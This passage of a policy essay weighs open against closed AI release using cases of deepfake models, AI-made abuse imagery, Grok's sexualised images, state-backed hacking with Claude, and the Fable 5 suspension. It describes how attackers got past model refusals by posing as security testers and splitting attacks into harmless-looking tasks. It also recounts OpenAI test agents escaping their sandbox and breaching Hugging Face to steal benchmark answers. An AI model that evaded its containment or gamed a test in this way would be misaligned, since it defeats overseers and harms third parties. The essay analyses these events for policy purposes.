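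### Models made to depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image models. On Civitai, they collected every model that its uploader had labeled "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, about four times the number of repositories Sokhansanj found when he searched for uncensored language models. People had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times since November 2022.

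The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models, leaving out variants that few people had downloaded. About 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44 per cent of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample were for depicting real people.

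Most subjects of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models were actors or musicians. But more than 1,000 models had labels linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of these subjects, a woman, had fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers found no sign that the subjects had consented.

The number of models meant for sexual pictures is harder to determine. Uploaders labelled 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such labels. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons. Nobody knows what people made with the 14.9 million downloads, and one download can lead to no pictures or to thousands.

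### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal permission to examine images of child sexual abuse. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). They found 3,443 AI-made videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 they found 6,310 AI-made images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

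The rate of growth depends heavily on whether one counts videos or reports. The number of videos grew about 265-fold in a year, while the number of reports containing realistic AI-made material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead analysts to a large collection. The foundation explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The totals don't show how many children are depicted, because some offenders make many images of the same child.

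The foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for these offenders, using the term loosely for models that people can download. These models run offline, and no company moderates the requests. On some dark web forums, offenders warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. These warnings and bans are better evidence that monitoring deters offenders than a provider's assurances would be, because they come from the offenders themselves.

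Some offenders are less careful. According to Indicator, the foundation also found that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Members of specialist forums probably know more about avoiding detection than the average offender, so their preferences may not be typical.

People can also fine-tune downloadable models specifically to make abuse images, which a general service with working filters doesn't allow. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts counted 202 such models on one forum. Some reproduced the likeness of children the analysts knew to be victims of earlier abuse, and others imitated child actors. Offenders have also trained models on images of a survivor the foundation calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties, and offered them as free downloads. Like the weights a developer releases, these files can't be recalled.

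### Grok, a closed service

On 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, began letting users alter real photographs by typing instructions to Grok, according to Newswav. X belongs to xAI, which makes Grok and runs it as a closed service. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and many users began asking the chatbot to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in *The New York Times*, put Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

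Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, drew its sample from about 4.6 million images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives the third estimate.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
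|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | none given |

The estimates vary partly because their definitions differ. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as those in sexual poses. Software can't tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to it, so the totals may include some images that people requested of themselves. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

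On 8 January X restricted image-making through the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

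xAI imposed the first limit after about ten days, and it took effect quickly. On the lower estimate, Grok posted 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in the meantime. Anyone with an X account could see the images, so difficulty with monitoring doesn't explain the delay. Closed release let the company stop the abuse but gave it no reason to do so promptly.

Some of the pressure to change Grok came from outside the company that runs it. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Governments and Apple could press a single company that was able to change the service for everyone. Nobody has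 that control over the Stable Diffusion variants already on people's computers.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced many more items in nine days, but a picture of someone in a bikini and an explicit video don't do the same harm. Grok's images are also hard to compare with downloads from Civitai, because nobody has measured how many sexual images people made per download. One for every eight downloads would have been enough to exceed the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues estimate for Grok.

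### An espionage campaign that a provider ended

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its closed model Claude to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

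Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. Several copies of Claude worked on these jobs at once. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and labelled public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

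Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. It then improved its filters for detecting attacks. Advocates of closed release say it allows this kind of response, but here the response came after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams, and closing Claude accounts doesn't remove that access.

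Detection can also take longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that stole another customer's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key at first look to the provider as if they came from the customer who owns it.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an automated attack on government systems in Taiwan. The attackers stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that they ran up to eight AI agents in parallel, in 12 waves over about four days in early July, and broke into 85 employee accounts.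 Between attempts, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques that suited their target. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Dream notes that the system needed a good deal of human tuning before it could do this.

Dream learned of the attack from an archive of nearly 1,400 files it found online. If the attackers had protected the archive, the public might never have found out how they worked.

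CyberScoop attributes the attack to "open-source artificial intelligence models", and Axios mentions open-source agents. The programs that Dream identified, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which pass instructions to a model and carry out its commands. That model may be open or closed, and according to TechRadar, Dream's report doesn't name it. The attackers got past the model's refusals by presenting their work as authorised testing, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. Attackers with the model's weights could have removed the refusals instead, but those using an unaltered open model would also have needed the trick, so it doesn't show which kind of model they used. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no confirmed success with an open model, and this attack can't count as one because the model is unknown.

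TechRadar raises other doubts. Dream's report includes no confirmation from the victims and no technical traces that other investigators could check. Its summary says the attackers installed backdoors, but its detailed account says a login check blocked one. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed who the attackers were.

### Whether attackers avoid being watched

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who use closed models risk exposing their operations to the provider. Even if they open accounts under false names and talk the model into helping, the provider keeps a record. If it later discovers them, it can use that record to learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk has held attackers back. Since June 2026, GLM-5.2 has let them run long automated operations on eight rented or purchased processors that nobody monitors. He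 expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords.

The warnings on child abuse forums support Saxe, since those offenders avoid hosted models for fear of being watched. Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers misuse up to August, is evidence against his view. The people the company caught included extortionists and a group whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage. They either accepted the risk of being watched or underestimated it. Most of them started before GLM-5.2 was available, so it is too early to tell how many will switch. A reader of Saxe's essay pointed out that attackers hadn't taken up DeepSeek's capable open models as widely as one might expect, perhaps because large models are hard to run privately and companies that host them may monitor customers.

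Saxe thinks attackers will have these tools whatever anyone does, and he wants defenders to get the strongest closed models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, but his argument about observation is still one of the better reasons to think that releasing weights adds risk even when closed models are already more capable.

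### Why the records can't settle which is worse

Anthropic can count misuse of Claude because every request passes through its computers. It examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and says its automated safeguards and investigators had identified them. Nobody can compile such a list for copies of GLM-5.2, an open model, that people run on their own hardware.

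A hypothetical example shows how much unequal detection and reporting can distort the record. Suppose attackers run 1,000 operations with a closed model and 1,000 with open models on private machines. The closed model's provider detects 30 per cent of the operations that use it and publishes 10 per cent of those, which makes 30 known cases. Investigators find 1 per cent of the open-model operations and publish half of those, which makes five. The public record would then contain six times as many attacks with closed models, although the true numbers are equal.

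The distortion also varies between companies. Anthropic publishes reports on its most notable cases, which it says aren't typical. A provider that publishes nothing will look safer than it is. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, head of technical research at AlgorithmWatch, writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images. Outsiders could measure Grok's output only because the chatbot posted so much of it in public.

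Records of image abuse have different gaps. Researchers can count deepfake models because people advertise them on public sites, but they rarely see the pictures made with them at home. With child abuse images, analysts see the pictures but often can't tell which model produced them, because offenders can strip out the identifying data. Apps that undress people in photographs are hard to classify as open or closed, since the owner may be running an open model on a server that customers reach like any closed service.

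| Record | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 34,439 "Celebrity" models and 14.9 million downloads | People share tools for depicting real people, mostly women, on a large scale | How many pictures people made, and how many were sexual |
| 6,310 AI-made abuse images in half a year | Analysts are finding more, and nearly all show girls | How many exist, how many children they depict, and usually which model made them |
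| 1.8 to 3 million sexualised Grok images | One closed service can do very widespread harm within days | What people made privately in the app |
| 832 banned Claude accounts | A minimum for cyber misuse of Claude, and how attackers use it | What Anthropic missed, and misuse of any other model |
| The GTG-1002 campaign | A provider can find and cut off an operation in progress | How often providers fail to |
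| The Taiwan attack | Attackers can direct agents at a government with little supervision | Whether the model was open or closed |

A fair comparison of open and closed release would need a rate of harm per user or per task, which none of these counts gives. They are more useful for showing how each kind of harm happens. Downloadable image models let offenders build a tool for targeting one victim and keep it, while Grok made a cruder tool available to everyone on a social network.

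### Who is harmed and who gains

Deepfakes are a clear case of concentrated harm, and many of the victims are children. British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

Open image models also have many ordinary users, including designers, animators and hobbyists, who benefit from harmless variants. Judging by their names, about 90 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, and about 69 per cent of the Flux variants, were neither sexual nor designed to depict a real person. The people who uploaded deepfake models to Civitai don't seem to have done it for money, as they had received only about $1,500 in tips altogether. X may have gained more from Grok. On 6 January,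 X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, but didn't mention the images.

Cyberattacks usually harm more people than faked sexual pictures do. The extortion group that Anthropic described reached airline systems holding records of tens of millions of passengers, most of whom would lose much less than a woman whose colleagues have seen a faked sexual picture of her. The people harmed by an attack may also use software that programmers write with the same models, so there is more overlap between those who benefit from the models and those who are harmed.

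### Remedies that don't depend on the type of release

Hosting sites can reduce the supply of models made for abuse. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai's rules covered the images on its pages but didn't clearly prohibit the models themselves. The sites also attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the gap. But Civitai did clearly ban realistic depictions of minors. The researchers found no models that broke this ban, and the site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images.

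Supply is also concentrated. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat offenders and asking uploaders for evidence of consent. These measures would make the models harder for casual users to find but would do little about private forums, where members send small adapter files directly to one another.

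App stores can act against services that people can use without technical skill, as Apple's threat to Grok suggests. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. App stores can remove an app without establishing whether the model behind it is open.

Police don't need to know that either if they can find the person who made or shared the picture. In the Spanish case, investigators identified 11 boys involved. In South Korea, where this kind of abuse spread through more than 200 schools, universities and military units in 2024, over 80 per cent of the people arrested were teenagers. The government has since made it a crime even to possess such images. Pupils who target their own classmates are much easier to trace than anonymous users of a dark web forum, and schools can reach them before the police need to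 get involved.

The best protections against cyberattacks also obstruct attackers whether they use Claude, an open model or no AI at all. After the Taiwan attack, for example, TechRadar advised rejecting login tokens that lack a valid signature and requiring a second proof of identity before anyone enters a sensitive system.

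## Four cases: Taiwan, Hugging Face, the Fable 5 suspension and GLM-5.3

Taiwan makes social media platforms check who is paying for an advertisement, another remedy that works whatever kind of model an offender uses. Audrey Tang credits a citizens' assembly with the policy's success, and the case is the best-known example of the public deciding what to do about a harm from AI. The other three cases date from the summer of 2026 and bear more directly on the choice between open and closed models.

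### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam advertisements

In March 2024 Tang, then digital minister, opened Facebook and saw a deepfake of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, offering investment advice in Mandarin. Many such deepfakes were costing Taiwanese people money. According to Tang's account in AI Frontiers, the government sent 200,000 random text messages asking citizens what to do, and 447 people who were representative of the population then deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously backed new laws within months, and by 2025, Tang says, the scam advertisements "were gone".

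The assembly certainly took place. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* confirms the date (23 March) and the number of participants, though the lab helped run the event. The fullest record, *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, differs from Tang's account on several points.

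Fewer than 1 per cent of the messages brought a valid reply, 1,760 in all. From the people who replied, the organisers chose participants by sex, age and region, and the group came fairly close to the population on all three. It was much less representative on education and work. About 88 per cent of participants had at least a college degree, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet at work, against a target of 54 per cent.

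Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in small groups, using software that shared out speaking time. They also asked eight experts questions and answered the same survey before and after.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
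| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms for harmful use of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Offending AI systems should stop until someone has reviewed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Nearly everyone already wanted fines before the discussion began. Deliberation had its largest effect on the last proposal, which more than a quarter of the participants stopped agreeing with. An ordinary poll, without deliberation, would have shown overwhelming support for it. But most participants gave "primary" responsibility to both the platforms and the government, so officials had to decide between them.

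The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly, and parliament passed it on 12 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024). The article doesn't mention a unanimous vote. Platforms that carry fraudulent ads face fines of up to NT$100 million, about $3 million.

The assembly probably didn't originate this policy. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice dates the government's anti-fraud strategy to July 2022, and a 2023 law already required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. The four questions put to the assembly were about misinformation and deepfakes in general, not scam advertisements. The digital ministry claims only that the assembly's findings correspond to the draft law. The citizens may have made it easier to pass a strict version of the law, but no record shows which clauses they changed.

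The scams also continued. The premier reported in August 2025 that monthly fraud cases had fallen from an average of 19,000 in 2024 to 15,000 that July, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Investment scams had halved in a year, from over 175 cases a day to 87. Most victims realise what has happened only about six months later, so these counts lag behind the scams themselves. A later press release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That is roughly 380,000 a month.

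The most independent check comes from a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, published by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). The ministry told Reuters that advertisements for investment scams had fallen by 96 per cent. In Meta's own tests, scam advertisements fell immediately by at most 29 per cent when advertisers were verified. The figures needn't conflict, because Taiwan also scans advertisements with its own AI system and takes reports from the public, and the ministry measured a longer period.

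The documents also show that Meta obeyed because Taiwanese regulators had threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits in Taiwan. Small countries can evidently influence a large foreign company if they can make disobedience expensive enough.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. According to one internal document, the harm moved along with the revenue. Oates's theorem assumes that a local rule affects only local people, but Taiwan's rule, though popular and sensible, also affected people elsewhere.

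Taiwan's experience supports Tang's claim that ordinary citizens can weigh rules about AI and that governments can listen to them. It doesn't show that citizens can align a model. The assembly gave advice and parliament passed a law about advertisements, but neither changed whatever model made the fake Huang. The closest anyone came to changing a model was on 17 April, when several international companies told the ministry they were willing to let Taiwan's evaluation centre test theirs. None of these steps required access to a model's weights.

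### The intrusion at Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its closed models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. The company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it applies to customers so that it could find the limit of the models' ability.

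The test computers had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software through an intermediary program called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, worked their way through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents then used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI confirmed that the agents got the answers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it publishes. Most of their about 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

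Hugging Face's AI-assisted alarms detected the intrusion. Its staff needed to analyse a log full of real attack commands to find out what the agents had touched. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

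This is a clear example of a central rule failing in a particular setting. A request to interpret working attack code is suspicious from most customers but was proper from Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew this, but Anthropic's filters didn't account for it. Other defenders had already had the same problem. In April, Helton (2026) described in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Anthropic's new safeguards blocked a harmless question about the settings of a common programming tool.

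The case doesn't involve a conflict of values, though. Hugging Face and Anthropic both wanted to stop the attacker, but the filters lacked information about who was asking. Hugging Face also doesn't mention retraining GLM-5.2 to suit its needs. The model's ordinary refusals were already weak enough, as CAISI found when it asked for attacks step by step, and that weakness helps criminals just as much. Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This concession is somewhat more credible because the company's business depends on open models.

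The intrusion also counts against a closed developer. OpenAI held the weights and ran the test on its own computers, but it didn't connect its models with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had announced the break-in publicly four days earlier. Keeping weights secret gives a company the chance to notice harm, but the company still has to monitor its models. OpenAI had switched off its customer safeguards for the test, so the case provides little evidence of how well those work. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which nobody could have done with a model that people had already downloaded.

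### Whether verified access would have been enough

A closed provider can check who a customer is and then relax its safeguards for that customer. Such schemes existed before the attack. Helton reports that Anthropic had started its Cyber Verification Program by April. OpenAI had a scheme called Trusted Access, which it opened to Hugging Face only after the breach. Anthropic also had a less restricted version of Fable 5, called Mythos 5, which Lawfare says is the same underlying model. Fable passes questions about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos has far fewer safeguards and is available only to a selected group of defenders.

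If Hugging Face had been in that group, it would probably have met few refusals and had a stronger model than GLM-5.2. It would also have had to send its attack records, which contained working passwords, to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, the records would have gone to the company whose models had broken in, though nobody knew that at the time.

Both solutions need preparation. A firm that applies for verification during an attack can't count on a quick answer, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before they need one. Eight processors would cost only $3,840 for four days at the $5 an hour each assumed earlier. A health service could rent them during an emergency if its staff had practised and it trusted the company that owned the processors with the data. Many hospitals don't have such staff. For them, a closed provider that had already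 verified every hospital in the country would be more useful than weights that nobody on duty knows how to run.

Verified access could therefore have solved the refusal problem, and it would suit many defenders better than running their own model. But it would not have kept the data in-house, and it leaves the provider to decide who gets an exception.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if Washington had banned Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that had refused. Sherman accepts that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws for later use, but wants officials to test whether American models help defenders before restricting the alternatives. The argument is sound if no American open-weight model could have done the analysis, but Hugging Face doesn't report trying one.

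### How customers lost Fable 5

Verified customers can lose access to a closed model too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most powerful public model. On 12 June, the US government sent it an order under export control rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees.

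Anthropic had no practical way to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The Cato Institute later reported that the two models were offline for nearly three weeks.

The government's reasons remain unclear. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says the administration reportedly acted after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and because it worried that China could get access to Mythos.

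If officials were right about the danger, closed release worked as its supporters intend, because a single letter was enough to cut off every possible attacker's access to the model at once. But outsiders cannot judge whether they were right. Anthropic argued that other models already offered the same capability, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

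The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* points out that supporters of open models made much the same argument in July: restricting one supplier doesn't remove a capability that others also provide, and it mainly hurts the people who obey the restriction. Anthropic's position is still consistent, because it wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled and never proposed to publish the weights.

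For a country that depends on foreign closed models, the terms of the order matter more than the three-week length of the suspension. The order made no exception for allies, hospitals or existing contracts, and it took effect the same day. A service contract that promises 99.9 per cent availability allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, so twenty days without the model would use up more than fifty years' allowance.

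The damage was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have relied on it yet, and most could go back to an older Anthropic model the same evening. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology firms but not a collapse of services. An order against a model that a country's hospitals had used for two years would do more damage, especially if they had spent months adapting it and no older model behaved the same way.

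Foreign customers could also fare worse in another suspension. In June they lost access together with Americans, who had votes and lawyers and complained loudly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. A provider that had checked could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to object.

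Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and cited the suspension as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose by 33 per cent. The pitch was fair in that no government can switch off a copy of the model that a health service already runs. But the service will get the next version only if Z.ai keeps publishing its models and the Chinese government keeps allowing it to.

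### The two-week review of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers, and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

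*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to build attacks improved more than Z.ai had intended. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-defended software, the score rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. These are Z.ai's own results.

Z.ai achieved this by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training, with a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, rather than training a new base model. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so a government or a rich company could have tried the same thing without waiting for Z.ai to publish anything. Few criminals could have, because the work needed a great deal of computing power and so many practice tasks that Z.ai had AI agents build some of them. Still, this limits any attempt to control release, because reviewing the new model can't undo the release of GLM-5.2.

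OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. His company sells a competing model and had lost control of its own agents a month earlier, though neither fact makes the warning wrong.

Z.ai's review was a short staged release in Solaiman's sense. Z.ai required organisations to register for two weeks and then published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them. Z.ai conceded from the start that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model afterwards. Any refusals it added during the review would therefore stop only people who didn't bother to remove them, so the main lasting benefit is the partners' head start.

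The two-week review gave defenders little extra time. Software maintainers were already struggling to keep up with the flaws that Anthropic had reported in the spring. Closed models had reached a similar level about four months before the review, according to Anthropic's later assessment, or six to seven months before it, according to Epoch AI. On those figures, the review gave defenders between 7 and 12 per cent more time.

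Z.ai also fixed the length of the review before it had results, so the public can't tell whether any finding would have made the company wait longer or withhold the weights. While the full model was under review, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that permits almost any use. Flash has less than half as many weights and may be much worse at hacking, but the company did not hold it back for the same two weeks.

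Independent tests suggest that the review did little to make the model refuse, since the model complied with all of Irregular's simulated attacks. It completed few of them, which is reassuring about its current ability but not about its safeguards.

Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any real attack to GLM-5.3 so far. This is weak evidence of safety, because private use leaves no records with a provider and the weights had been available for only a few months by December.

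The case shows that an open developer can look for dangers before it releases a model, announce what it finds and give some defenders early access. Nothing obliged Z.ai to do any of this, and its announcement gave software maintainers a warning they could act on. The case doesn't show that two weeks were enough, or that the right people got early access. A hospital that wasn't one of Z.ai's partners got the weights on the same day as anyone who wanted to attack it.

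## Release rules and arrangements between open and closed

Z.ai itself chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Governments are starting to take part of that choice away from developers. Some developers give outsiders more access than a chatbot provides, but don't release the weights. Each arrangement leaves communities some freedom to change a model and prevents some harms. Communities also need to know who has the final say, because permission to adapt a model is worth less if someone else can withdraw it.

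### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act imposes fewer duties on companies that release open models, unless the models are very powerful. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Article 53 removes both duties if the company publishes the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or make large users ask for separate permission, so a limit on resale like the one in Amazon's Ergo licence might also disqualify a model.

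A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single sums. Engineers estimate this number as six times the model's weights times its training tokens. For the larger Apertus model, that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold, so Apertus can keep the exemption. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to estimates by Epoch AI that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites. A company that offers one of those in the EU must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining companies a year later.

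These rules would barely affect the health service. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the service retrains a small model on 300 million tokens of local text, and the developer used 15 trillion, the service's share is 0.002 per cent. The service may have other duties because it uses AI in medical care, but those don't depend on who published the weights.

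The Act is aimed at large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. The developer decides whether to publish such a model, and the Commission can act only against the developer. It can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the order does not cover copies people already have. The systemic-risk duties also do not protect a woman whose likeness someone has trained into an image generator, because a model that runs on a laptop takes far less computing to train than the threshold for those duties.

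### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. However, *Geopolitical considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, warned that rival countries could learn from the design of open models and so weaken the effect of American chip controls.

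The Biden administration issued an export control on model weights in January 2025. As *The open weight paradox* explains, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless those weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them.

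The US government became stricter in 2026 and often acted informally. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

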